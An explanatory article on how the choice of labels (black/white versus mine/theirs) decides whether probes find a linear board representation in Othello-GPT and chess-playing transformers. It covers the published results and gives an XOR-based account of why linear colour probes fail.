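# How the choice of target variable makes a network's encoding of world state look linear or nonlinear

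## Background: world states, probes and the meaning of a linear encoding

A neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input and predicts some fact, such as whether a word is a noun. The method became prominent in the study of language and has since been applied to networks that learn from records of games, where a short program can check every fact exactly. Those facts make up the world state, which is everything the input sequence implies about the environment, such as which disc lies on each square of the board.

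Many probing studies also report whether an encoding looks linear, meaning that a probe can read it with a single matrix, or nonlinear, meaning that the probe needs an extra layer of computation. The result depends partly on which labels the researchers choose for the probe to predict. The standard example is a network trained on moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes failed to recover whether a disc was black or white, but they succeeded when researchers relabelled the same discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

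### Othello

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, and the game begins with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black always moves first. Each move must place a disc that outflanks at least one of the opponent's discs, meaning that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of those discs now has one of the player's own discs at each end. The player must then turn over every outflanked disc, which changes its colour. Play stops when neither side can move, and the player with more discs of their colour wins.

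An Othello disc stays on its square for the rest of the game, but its colour can change repeatedly. In World Othello's sample game, Black opens on C4, which traps the white disc on D4 between two black ones and turns it black. White replies on C3, which traps the D4 disc along a diagonal and turns it white again. A written record of this opening contains only "C4, C3", so a reader has to replay the moves to find the colour of D4.

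The players alternate, so the number of moves played is normally enough to work out who moves next. Black moves after an even number and White after an odd number. However, a player who cannot outflank anything forfeits the turn, and the opponent moves again. The count then gives the wrong player until another forfeit corrects it, so working out whose turn it is requires replaying the game.

### Othello-GPT

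Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on records of this kind and called it Othello-GPT. They wanted to know whether a network trained only to continue sequences learns surface correlations or builds an internal model of the process that produces the sequences. A board game suited the question because the true state of the "world" is always known.

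The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). A game is a string of these tokens, one per move. No token stands for a colour, a board position or a forfeited turn, and nothing in the input marks B4 and C4 as neighbours. The network has 8 layers and holds 512 numbers for each move. Li and colleagues started it from random weights and trained it to predict the next move at every point of a game. Their main training set contained 20 million games sampled at random from the tree of all legal games, so the moves obey the rules but follow no strategy. On such data, a network minimises its error by spreading its probability over the legal moves and giving none to the rest. The researchers trained a second copy on about 140,000 games from human championships.

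On games held back from training, the top prediction of the copy trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising whole games cannot explain the 0.01% rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate on unseen sequences was still only 0.02%. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs around it, and the input contains no colours. A network this accurate must therefore compute something that stands in for the colours, but its accuracy alone does not show whether that something resembles a board.

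### The residual stream

Inside a transformer, each token has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In Othello-GPT it is 512 numbers long. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that square, and each layer adds to it in two steps. With x for the stream as it enters a layer, the equations in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, come to this:

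mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

next x = mid + MLP(mid)

Attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier positions in the sequence. The MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each position separately. No component has access to later moves, so the vector at the tenth move can depend only on the first ten moves. This makes it the natural place to look for a summary of the game so far.

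Layers only add to the stream, so the stream's value after any layer is the starting vector plus every update written so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and notes that the stream is the only channel through which components pass information to one another across layers and positions.

### Probes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, describes the basic idea of probing as training a classifier to predict a property from a model's representations. For Othello, researchers freeze the trained network, run it on many games and save the residual stream at one layer after each move. An ordinary program replays the same games and records the correct state of every square. The researchers fit the probe on some of these pairs of activations and board states, measure its accuracy on the rest, and repeat this for each layer.

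A linear probe has the form

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

where x is the saved vector and W is a matrix with one row of 512 weights for each possible answer. With three answers per square, the product Wx gives three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts W alone. Between any two answers, a linear probe can draw only one flat boundary through the 512-dimensional space, with all the vectors on one side receiving the first answer and all those on the other side the second. A probe for all 64 squares is 64 of these matrices side by side, 98,304 weights in total.

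The usual nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ maps the vector to a set of hidden units, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and W₁ turns the result into scores. Each hidden unit is positive on one side of its own flat boundary and zero on the other. The probe can therefore apply different scoring rules in different regions of the space, so its final boundary can bend. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a probe with enough hidden units may do part of the computation that the researchers meant to find in the network.

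A variable is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it well on held-out data. What counts as "well" depends on the variable, because some variables are easy to predict from the input alone. Li and colleagues point out that whether an Othello square is occupied is already a linear function of the input, since a square is occupied if its token has appeared. The colour of the disc on a square can't be read from the input this way. The floor for a target is the score that simple features of the input can reach without the network's computation, and a probe's score is evidence about the network only to the extent that it beats that floor.

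### Three claims behind one word

When researchers write that a network "represents X linearly", they may mean that a linear probe can decode X from the network's activations, that the network encodes X as a fixed direction added to others in the residual stream, or that later layers use that direction to produce the output. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The additive claim is the core of the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states it as the idea that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors:

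x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction that represents a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. The intuition goes back to word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), found that his team's earlier wording had conflated the idea that every feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He regards the second idea as deeper. Under it, the vectors of features present together add, and a stronger feature has a longer vector, but a single feature may still occupy several dimensions. He offers this definition tentatively, and usage elsewhere varies. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations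 they treat as the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. A successful probe for one variable can support the weak form but has little bearing on the strong one.

Even when a network adds features together linearly, the direction that best reads a feature generally differs from the direction that writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation (how the network writes features) and linear accessibility (whether a linear probe can recover them) as separate assumptions, and illustrates the difference with features for "cat" and "happy". To use invented numbers, suppose the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). An input with cat at strength 2 and happy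 at strength 1 gives the vector (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this vector onto the "cat" direction gives 2.6 instead of 2, because the two directions overlap. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2, because its weights are perpendicular to the "happy" direction. A probe's weights are therefore not enough on their own to identify the direction the network uses to write a feature.

A linear probe can also recover a variable that the network never computed. For example, if a network kept a separate, recoverable direction for "occupied" on each square, a linear probe could add up the 64 readings to get the exact number of discs on the board.

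Nanda and colleagues note that probing is correlational. A probe can find a variable that the network computes but no later layer uses. Researchers can test whether the network uses the variable by intervening, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

One theoretical result connects these claims. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* starts with three notions from the literature that have no obvious link: parallel differences between word vectors, prediction by logistic regression, and steering vectors, which change one attribute of the output when added to the activations. It reports a proof that the three coincide for a language model, given the softmax at its output and a suitable way of measuring angles. The proof covers concepts that vary the output words and the space that feeds the final softmax, so it doesn't guarantee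 the same for a board square that a probe reads from a middle layer.

### Why a linear encoding is useful to find

A transformer's components read from the residual stream through matrices. According to *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, attention heads use their query and key matrices, and an MLP uses its first matrix. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each read, but such accounts usually ignore this.) The next component can therefore read a fact that lies along a direction with a single multiplication. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear encodings may arise because a matrix can easily pick out a different subset of linear features for each neuron, though they don't claim this is a full explanation.

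Linearity also lets researchers trace a fact to its source. Suppose a probe's weights w give a reading w·x. Since x is a sum of the embedding and all earlier updates, the reading splits exactly into one term for each:

w·x = w·(embedding) + w·(first update) + w·(second update) + …

Each term is the contribution of one attention head or MLP, so a researcher can see which components raised or lowered the reading. A nonlinear probe's output can't be split this way, because applying the probe to each part and adding the results doesn't give its output on the whole.

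A linear encoding is also simpler to edit. To change what the stream encodes, a researcher adds a multiple of the relevant direction to it, x′ = x + αd, where α sets the strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) lists refusal, truthfulness and personality among the language model traits that researchers have controlled this way. With a nonlinear probe, Li and colleagues had to search for the edited vector by gradient descent.

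### The target variable as a choice

All of this assumes that the researcher has already chosen the target variable, the quantity the probe should predict. The network itself supplies only activations. Li and colleagues labeled each square black, white or empty, which is how most people would describe a board.

The same fact can often be described in several ways. On a north-south railway line, we can record each station's platform as east or west of the track, or as on the driver's left or right. A map-maker needs the first description, and a driver about to open the doors needs the second. A platform always keeps its east-or-west label, but its left-or-right label switches when the train comes back the other way. Anyone who knows the direction of travel can convert one label into the other without losing information. This conversion is a relabelling, and the direction of travel is a context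 variable, meaning a fact used to convert one labelling into another.

Othello has the same structure, with the player to move in place of the direction of travel. Absolute labels call each square black, white or empty. Player-relative labels call it mine, theirs or empty, from the side of the player about to move. The opening described earlier gives these labels, absolute first and player-relative second:

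| Square | Start (Black to move) | After Black plays C4 (White to move) | After White plays C3 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | white, theirs | black, theirs | white, theirs |
| E4 | black, mine | black, theirs | black, mine |
| E5 | white, theirs | white, mine | white, theirs |
| C4 | empty, empty | black, theirs | black, mine |

D4 changes colour twice but is labelled "theirs" throughout, while E4 keeps its colour but changes its player-relative label at every move. Given the player to move, either column of labels can be worked out from the other, but the two columns are different functions of the game and so give a probe different targets.

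Nanda and colleagues use an example from physics to show how much the choice of target variable can matter. Newton's law of gravitation divides by the square of the distance between two bodies. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is that squared distance. A researcher who probes for distance will find a curved relationship and may report a nonlinear encoding, while one who probes for squared distance will find a perfectly linear relationship. Nanda and colleagues leave open which report is correct, since that depends on which quantity one takes to be the natural feature.

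## The Othello and chess results: one board, two labellings

Li et al. and Nanda et al. probed the same trained copy of Othello-GPT and drew opposite conclusions about whether it encodes the board linearly. The studies differed mainly in the labels their probes had to predict. Other researchers have since found the same split in a newly trained Othello network and in networks trained on chess.

### Linear probes fail on black and white

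Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty and trained a separate probe for each square at each of the eight layers. They fitted the probes on 80% of the saved activations and measured the error rate on the remaining 20%. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong after each layer, for an untrained network and for copies trained on human games or random games.

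| After layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, human games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, human games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
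| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did poorly everywhere. Their best error rate was 20.4%, or about 13 wrong squares per board, and training the network on 20 million games lowered the error by only a few percentage points compared with the untrained network. Probes on the untrained network did better than guessing because even random weights preserve some information about which moves have occurred. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on 47% of squares. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half as many, or about 23.5%. The linear probes came close to this, which suggests they had learned where the discs were but very little about their colours.

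The nonlinear probes reached an error of 1.7% after the seventh layer, about one wrong square per board. To check that the probe was not computing the colours itself, Li and colleagues ran the same test on the untrained network, where its error stayed near 26%, almost the same as a linear probe's. They also edited the activations so that the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

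Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way". They carefully compared linear and nonlinear probes, using the same network, squares and labels for both, but they did not try a different labelling.

### How Nanda found the relabelling

Nanda first reported a linear encoding in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a March 2023 blog post. He expected networks to store features as directions that a matrix can read, and the 2022 result seemed to leave two options. Either the network used a nonlinear code, or it stored some simpler variables linearly and the nonlinear probe computed black and white from them. He leaned towards the simpler variables, but he took the successful edits as moderate evidence for a nonlinear code. He later learned that Chris Olah had predicted that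 the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had thought the representation was nonlinear.

Nanda began by looking for parts of the network he could understand, rather than by choosing new labels. He reached the main results in about 20 hours over two and a half days. He noticed early on that some attention heads attended only to moves of the same parity as the current one (every other move), but he didn't understand what this clue meant until later.

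The decisive clue came from a single neuron, which Nanda found by activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies one internal value from one run into the other, and checks how much of the difference in output the copy restores. Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version with a different thirtieth move, so that a square he calls C0 was a legal next move in the first version but not in the second. He then copied neurons across one at a time. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored 75% of the network's preference for C0. Nanda numbers both squares and layers from zero, so layer 5 is the sixth of eight.

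To find out what the neuron responded to, he ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where the neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game the neuron was active on alternate moves, which were the even moves in some games and the odd moves in others. This pattern made little sense in terms of black and white, but it became clear when he swapped the colours of the whole board on every second move, because D1 then always held an opponent's disc and E2 a disc of the player about to move.

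The rules of Othello explain the pattern. C0, D1 and E2 are adjacent on a diagonal. If the opponent has a disc on D1 and the player to move has one on E2, the player can legally place a disc on C0, because this traps the opponent's disc. The neuron detects this one way that C0 can be a legal move. The condition is the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs", but when they are labelled black and white, the neuron appears to change its meaning every turn.

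Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". To test this, he trained one linear probe on positions where Black was about to move, another on positions where White was, and a third on all positions. The labels were still black, white and empty. But in positions where Black is about to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so splitting the data by turn has the same effect as relabelling it.

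The probe for Black's turns and the probe for White's turns were each nearly perfect on their own half of the positions. With its black and white answers swapped, the probe for Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns, though it did worse on the corner squares. The difference between the "black" and "white" directions in one probe was nearly the negative of the same difference in the other. The direction that means "black" on Black's turn therefore means "white" on White's turn, so a single linear probe trained to label squares black or white across all positions has no consistent direction to learn.

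This first test had easier conditions than the 2022 work. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaves oddly, and dropped games where a player had to pass. He also read the activations at a single layer. He described the edits he made with his probes as case studies and the weakest part of the work.

### The layer-by-layer comparison

Nanda then wrote a full paper with Andrew Lee and Wattenberg. They used one probe for all positions and changed the labels to mine, yours and empty. They trained the probe on games from the same source as the network's training data and tested it on 1,000 held-out games. The table shows the percentage of squares that each probe got right. It uses the paper's layer names, where x0 is the residual stream before the first layer and x1 is the stream after it.

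| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 37 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99 |
| x5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

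With the relative labels, a linear probe beats the nonlinear probe on absolute labels in every row. At its best accuracy, 99.6%, it gets roughly one square wrong in every four boards, while the linear probe on absolute labels gets 16 wrong on each board. Nanda and colleagues found that the relative probe's accuracy falls towards the end of the game, but they could not tell whether the network fails to compute the late board correctly or no longer needs all of it to find legal moves.

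The two papers' tables are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues report error rates and Nanda and colleagues report accuracies, so the 20.4% error in the 2022 table is equivalent to an accuracy of 79.6%. That is about five points better than the 2023 result for the same kind of probe and labels, and neither paper explains the gap. The 2022 table also starts after the first layer, while the 2023 table starts before it.

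The last column of the 2023 table also seems to be misaligned with the columns beside it. At x0 the stream holds only the latest move and its place in the sequence, and the two black-and-white probes score about 62% there, no better than the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by always choosing the likeliest answer for each square at each move. A probe seems unlikely to reach 90.9% from the same vector. The last column would make sense if its values began after the first layer, and results from another research group, described below, fit that reading. If so, the relative probe's lead is smaller at most layers than the table suggests, but it still leads at every layer where both kinds of probe have a score.

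The baselines for the untrained network differ even more. Li and colleagues' linear probes got 71 to 73% of squares right on an untrained network, while those of Nanda and colleagues got only 34 to 37%. The lower figure is strange, because a probe that always answered "empty" would get about 53% on Li and colleagues' data, and Nanda and colleagues don't explain it. Li and colleagues' baseline is the better one for judging how much the network's training contributed. The linear probes for black and white barely beat it, while the relative probes do much better.

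### Replications in Othello

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network with eight attention heads on random legal games, then fitted linear probes with both sets of labels. With the black/white labels, accuracy was between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer. With the mine/yours labels, it was 90.8% after the first layer, 94.8% after the second and 97.1% after the third, and levelled off at 99.5% from the sixth. These figures nearly match the last column of the 2023 table, but one layer later, so that column probably starts after the first layer.

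Hazineh and colleagues started from new random weights, so the relative encoding cannot be an accident of the one network that Li and colleagues released. They also tried smaller networks, with one to eight layers and either one or eight heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes recovered the relative board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks. But when the researchers edited that board, the network's move predictions did not change to match, so a network can contain a linearly decodable board and make little use of it.

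The attention heads also fit the view that the network computes its board in terms of mine and yours. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all heads in the third and fourth layers attended either to the moves of the player about to move or to those of the opponent, but only about a fifth did by the seventh layer. Because the players normally alternate, a head can pick out one side's moves by attending to every second position in the sequence, without information about colour. Nanda and colleagues saw heads of this kind too, and took them as a further sign that the board is computed this way.

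In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* reported new probes on the original network released by Li and colleagues. With squares labelled black, white or empty, a linear probe reached 74.5% and a nonlinear probe 89.2%. The paper estimates that knowing only where the discs are would allow a higher score than the linear probe's 74.5%. With squares labelled mine, theirs or empty, the linear probe reached 98.6% and the nonlinear probe 98.5%, so a hidden layer adds nothing with these relative labels.

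The linear scores barely change across these studies, but the nonlinear score on black and white is 89.2% here and above 98% in the earlier work. Probe size may be one reason, because Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes became more accurate as they added hidden units.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network holds a second copy of the board elsewhere in its activations. The researchers trained a linear probe for each square at the end of layer 5 on 50,000 games, and it scored 99.4% on 10,000 others. They then removed the directions the probe used from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. It scored 33%, which they treat as chance for three classes. This is evidence that the network has no second linear code for the board at that layer. The 33% needs the same caution as the 2023 baseline, because a probe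 that always predicted "empty" would normally score higher.

Other recent work has adopted the result without testing it again, and so provides no independent evidence for it. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) trains its probes on own, enemy and empty from the start, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) presents the relative encoding as background.

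### The same pattern in chess

Chess is a useful test because its pieces never change colour. A network that stored absolute colours would not need to update the label for a white pawn on e4 while the pawn stayed there, whereas a network that stored mine and theirs would have to change it after every move. If ease of storage were all that mattered, we would expect chess networks to use absolute colours.

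Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained transformers on chess game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks read these one character at a time and were given no information about the rules or the board. His probes sorted each square into 13 classes, one for blank and one for each of the six kinds of piece in each colour.

In Othello each move is one token, so the researcher can read the activations after every token. In the chess text a move takes several characters, and halfway through "Nf3" it isn't clear which board a probe should decode. Karvonen therefore read the activations only at fixed points in the text. For White he used every full stop after a move number, where the network is about to predict White's move. For Black he used the space after each of White's moves. Following Nanda's first approach, he trained one set of probes on White's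 turns and a separate set on Black's.

These probes classified 99.2% of squares correctly on his best network, which had 16 layers and was trained on games played by a strong chess program. A linear probe trained on all moves with white and black labels reached 86%. He does not say which network gave the 86%, so the gap is approximate. A probe on an untrained network scored about 71%.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) repeated the measurements on 10,000 held-out games with networks trained on 16 million human games. The 16-layer network reached 99.6% and the 8-layer network 99.1%, compared with about 75% for untrained networks of the same sizes. The baseline is high because many chess squares are easy to predict, being empty or still holding their starting piece. The difference is clearer for individual pieces. On the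 F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed pieces and false alarms, the untrained networks scored around 0.5 for knights and bishops, and the trained ones about 0.99.

Linear probes trained on absolute labels (black or white) fail less badly in chess than in Othello, where they do little better than probes on an untrained network. One likely reason is that chess pieces start on their own side of the board and many stay there, so a square's location is a fair predictor of its piece's colour.

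Karvonen explains the relative encoding by proposing that the network learns one procedure for finding a move from a board and reuses it for both players. The accuracy of his probes alone does not prove this, because two separately trained sets of probes would also succeed if the network used unrelated directions for White's turns and Black's turns. For Othello, Nanda ruled out unrelated directions by showing that Nanda's two probes were nearly negations of each other.

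Some evidence on this point for chess comes from a method that uses no labels. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello networks. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of directions, and the researcher then checks what each direction responds to. Most of the directions they could interpret described the board from the side of the player about to move, for example "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". However, they measured only activations from just before White's move, where "mine" and "white" mean the same thing, so the support for the relative encoding comes from their reading of individual directions rather than from the scores.

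In chess, the network may encode more than whether a piece is mine or theirs. Karvonen and colleagues found a direction that responded to a knight on e2 when Black was about to move and to a knight on e7 when White was. They suggest that it represents an enemy knight one square in front of the enemy's back row, which would mean that the network also flips the board to match the player's point of view. They base this interpretation on a few examples. If it holds more widely, probes with fixed square names miss part of the structure, even when they use relative colours.

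In the same paper's appendix on board representation, Karvonen and colleagues read the board at every full stop in the move text, where it is always White's turn, and left out pieces still on their starting squares. Without those pieces, an autoencoder trained on the first layer, where the network has hardly begun to compute the board, scored 0.01. It scored 0.52 when they were counted, because a character's position in the text is enough to predict much of an early board. Leaving them out lowered the score of the linear probes at the sixth layer only from 0.99 to 0.98.

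Later work on chess has shifted to how the networks compute the board. Mei's 2025 workshop abstract, *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, takes the linear encoding as established and proposes an algorithm that a chess transformer could use to produce it.

### Human games

The one reported failure is on the copy of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on human championship games. Karvonen writes that the linear probing that worked on the random-game network gave poor results on this one, but he gives no scores. Nanda also thought that this network had a much worse model of the board. In the 2022 table, even the nonlinear probes had an error of at least 9.4% on it, compared with 1.7% on the random-game network, so the problem is not specific to linear probes or to the choice of labels.

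Karvonen suspected that the championship network had been trained on too few games. It had about 112,000, after Li and colleagues set aside a fifth for validation, while the other network had 20 million. His chess networks support this, since those trained on 16 million human games developed an accurate, linearly decodable board representation. Human play therefore doesn't in itself prevent a linear encoding. But the comparison doesn't settle what went wrong in Othello, because the game differs as well as the amount of data. Training an Othello network on several million games between strong players would test his explanation directly.

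### What the later results overturned

A single matrix can read Othello-GPT's representation of the board almost perfectly when the labels are relative to the player about to move, so the representation is not essentially nonlinear. Li and colleagues' measurements were sound, and later researchers who repeated them with black and white labels also got poor results from linear probes. But Li and colleagues mistakenly inferred a property of the network from a result that also depended on the labels. Nanda and colleagues describe their work as adding to the 2022 study and not contradicting it. Their work is consistent with the study's experiments, but it does contradict the claim that the representation is nonlinear "in an essential way".

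The linear probe's success strengthened the claim that the network represents a board. A linear probe can compute much less than a nonlinear one, so the network must have done most of the work of determining the colours itself. Nanda and colleagues also changed the predicted moves by adding the probe's directions to the residual stream, with about as few errors as Li and colleagues' more complicated edits.

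*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven families of language model, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, all trained on Othello moves. Without any labels for the board, the researchers could match the models' internal representations of moves to the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy. This supports the claim that these networks learn a board, but because it concerns the board's layout and not the colours of the discs, it doesn't show whether they encode the discs as black and white or as mine and theirs.

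## Why a linear probe can miss a linear encoding

A linear probe can read from Othello-GPT whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the number of moves played is normally enough to tell whose turn it is. Together these determine the disc's colour, yet linear probes trained on colour fail. Colour is the exclusive-or of the two facts, and a linear probe can't compute the exclusive-or of two facts in any network that stores them only as separate directions.

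### Colour as a product of two signs

Take a square with a disc on it and write each fact as a sign. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × s

A disc labeled "mine" is black on Black's turn, and a disc labeled "theirs" is black on White's turn. If "mine," Black's turn and a black disc are each coded as +1, and their opposites as −1, the disc's color is the product of the other two values. The disc is white when exactly one of those values is −1, a pattern called exclusive-or (XOR).

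Now suppose that the network writes both facts in the simplest linear way:

x = m v + s u + noise

Here v and u are fixed directions, and the noise is everything else in the residual stream. We assume that the noise averages to zero and is independent of m and s, and that the four combinations of m and s are equally common.

| m | s | Colour | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | black | v + u |
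| −1 | −1 | black | −v − u |
| +1 | −1 | white | v − u |
| −1 | +1 | white | −v + u |

The two black rows average to zero, and so do the two white rows. If we draw v and u at right angles and equally long, the four points are the corners of a square, with black on two opposite corners and white on the other two. No straight line separates black from white, so no linear probe can label all four points correctly.

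Nanda's probes for Black's turns and White's turns were nearly negations of each other because c equals m on Black's turns and −m on White's.

### The equal-means theorem

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result in *LEACE*, while studying how to remove a concept from a network's activations so that no linear classifier can detect it. They showed that a linear classifier can't improve on a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation.

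One direction of the proof uses the fact that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is a convex function of the probe's scores. Within a class, the average loss is therefore at least the loss at the average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is also its score on the class's average activation. Replacing every activation with its class average therefore can't increase the probe's loss. If all the classes share one average, every example then has the same activation, and the best a probe can do is predict each class with probability equal to its frequency.

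Conversely, if the averages differ, the constant guess is not the best linear probe, because shifting its weights slightly along the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

The theorem applies to average loss, but not necessarily to accuracy. With little noise, a probe that predicts "black" only when m + s is greater than 1 gets three of the four rows right, or 75%. Training on cross-entropy doesn't lead to this probe, because the loss on the fourth row at least cancels the gains on the other three. But a researcher could find it by fitting a probe another way, so a score of 75% or less doesn't show that a linear probe has recovered an XOR. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks members of one class above members of another. Even when the classes have equal averages, a linear score can be informative on that measure, and nonlinear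 predictors may still recover the class.

A probe for a real board also has a third class, "empty". The network's average activation is different when a square is empty than when it is occupied, so a linear probe can learn to recognise empty squares even though it can't tell black from white.

### Two hidden units are enough

A nonlinear probe can recover the colour from the same activations with very little extra machinery. Its hidden units first take weighted sums of x, so one unit can compute m + s and another −m − s. Each unit then applies ReLU, and the output layer adds the results:

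c = ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s) − 1

| m | s | ReLU(m + s) | ReLU(−m − s) | Result | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | white |

The first unit is active only when the disc is mine and it is Black's turn, and the second only when the disc is theirs and it is White's turn. In both cases the disc is black. The probe does all the nonlinear computation, so the network only has to linearly encode whether the disc is mine or theirs and whose turn it is.

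Nanda speculated that the probe in the 2022 study did something like this, extracting "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and taking their XOR. The construction shows that two hidden units per square are enough for such a probe, but someone would have to examine the trained probe's weights to determine whether it found this solution.

The construction also shows a limit of the control that Li and colleagues ran on an untrained network. That control ruled out the possibility that the probe worked out the whole board from the list of moves, but not that it took m and s from the trained network and multiplied them, because the untrained network had no m.

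### Comparing the account with the measured scores

If this account is right, a linear probe for black, white and empty should recognise the empty squares and guess the colour of the rest. Its expected accuracy can be estimated with a rough calculation, which is not a published result. After t moves, the board holds t + 4 discs. According to Nanda, Othello-GPT reads the first 59 moves of a 60-move game, so the number of discs runs from 5 to 63 and averages 34. That leaves an average of 30 of the 64 squares empty. A probe that gets all the empty squares right and guesses the other colours at random would be right on 47 of the 64 squares on average, or 73.4%.

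Li and colleagues give conflicting figures for a constant guess of "empty". Their main text lists 52.95% in a passage about error rates, while a footnote gives the error as 47%. The count of discs supports reading 52.95% as the error. The benchmark given above for a probe that knows only where the discs are should therefore be 26.6% error, not 23.5%, which was based on the footnote. The best linear probe on the untrained network had an error of 26.7%, almost exactly the corrected benchmark.

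Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. both found that linear probes with absolute labels scored about 75% on trained networks. The estimate is therefore one or two points too low, probably because "mine" and "theirs" are not equally common. Each move adds a disc of the player's own and flips at least one of the opponent's, so the player who has just moved tends to have more discs.

If each move turns over one disc, it shifts the difference in disc count by three in the mover's favour. Since the players alternate, whoever has just moved leads by half of this on average, or 1.5 discs. If moves turn over two discs on average, the lead is 2.5. A linear probe that can decode whose turn it is can use this lead by labelling every disc with the colour of the player who has just moved. On average, it labels more discs correctly than random guessing would, by half the lead, which raises the expected score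 to 74.6% in the first case and 75.4% in the second. In the derivation, m is then no longer balanced, so the black and white averages differ slightly along u. Some squares may also favour one colour at particular stages of the game, which would raise the score a little more.

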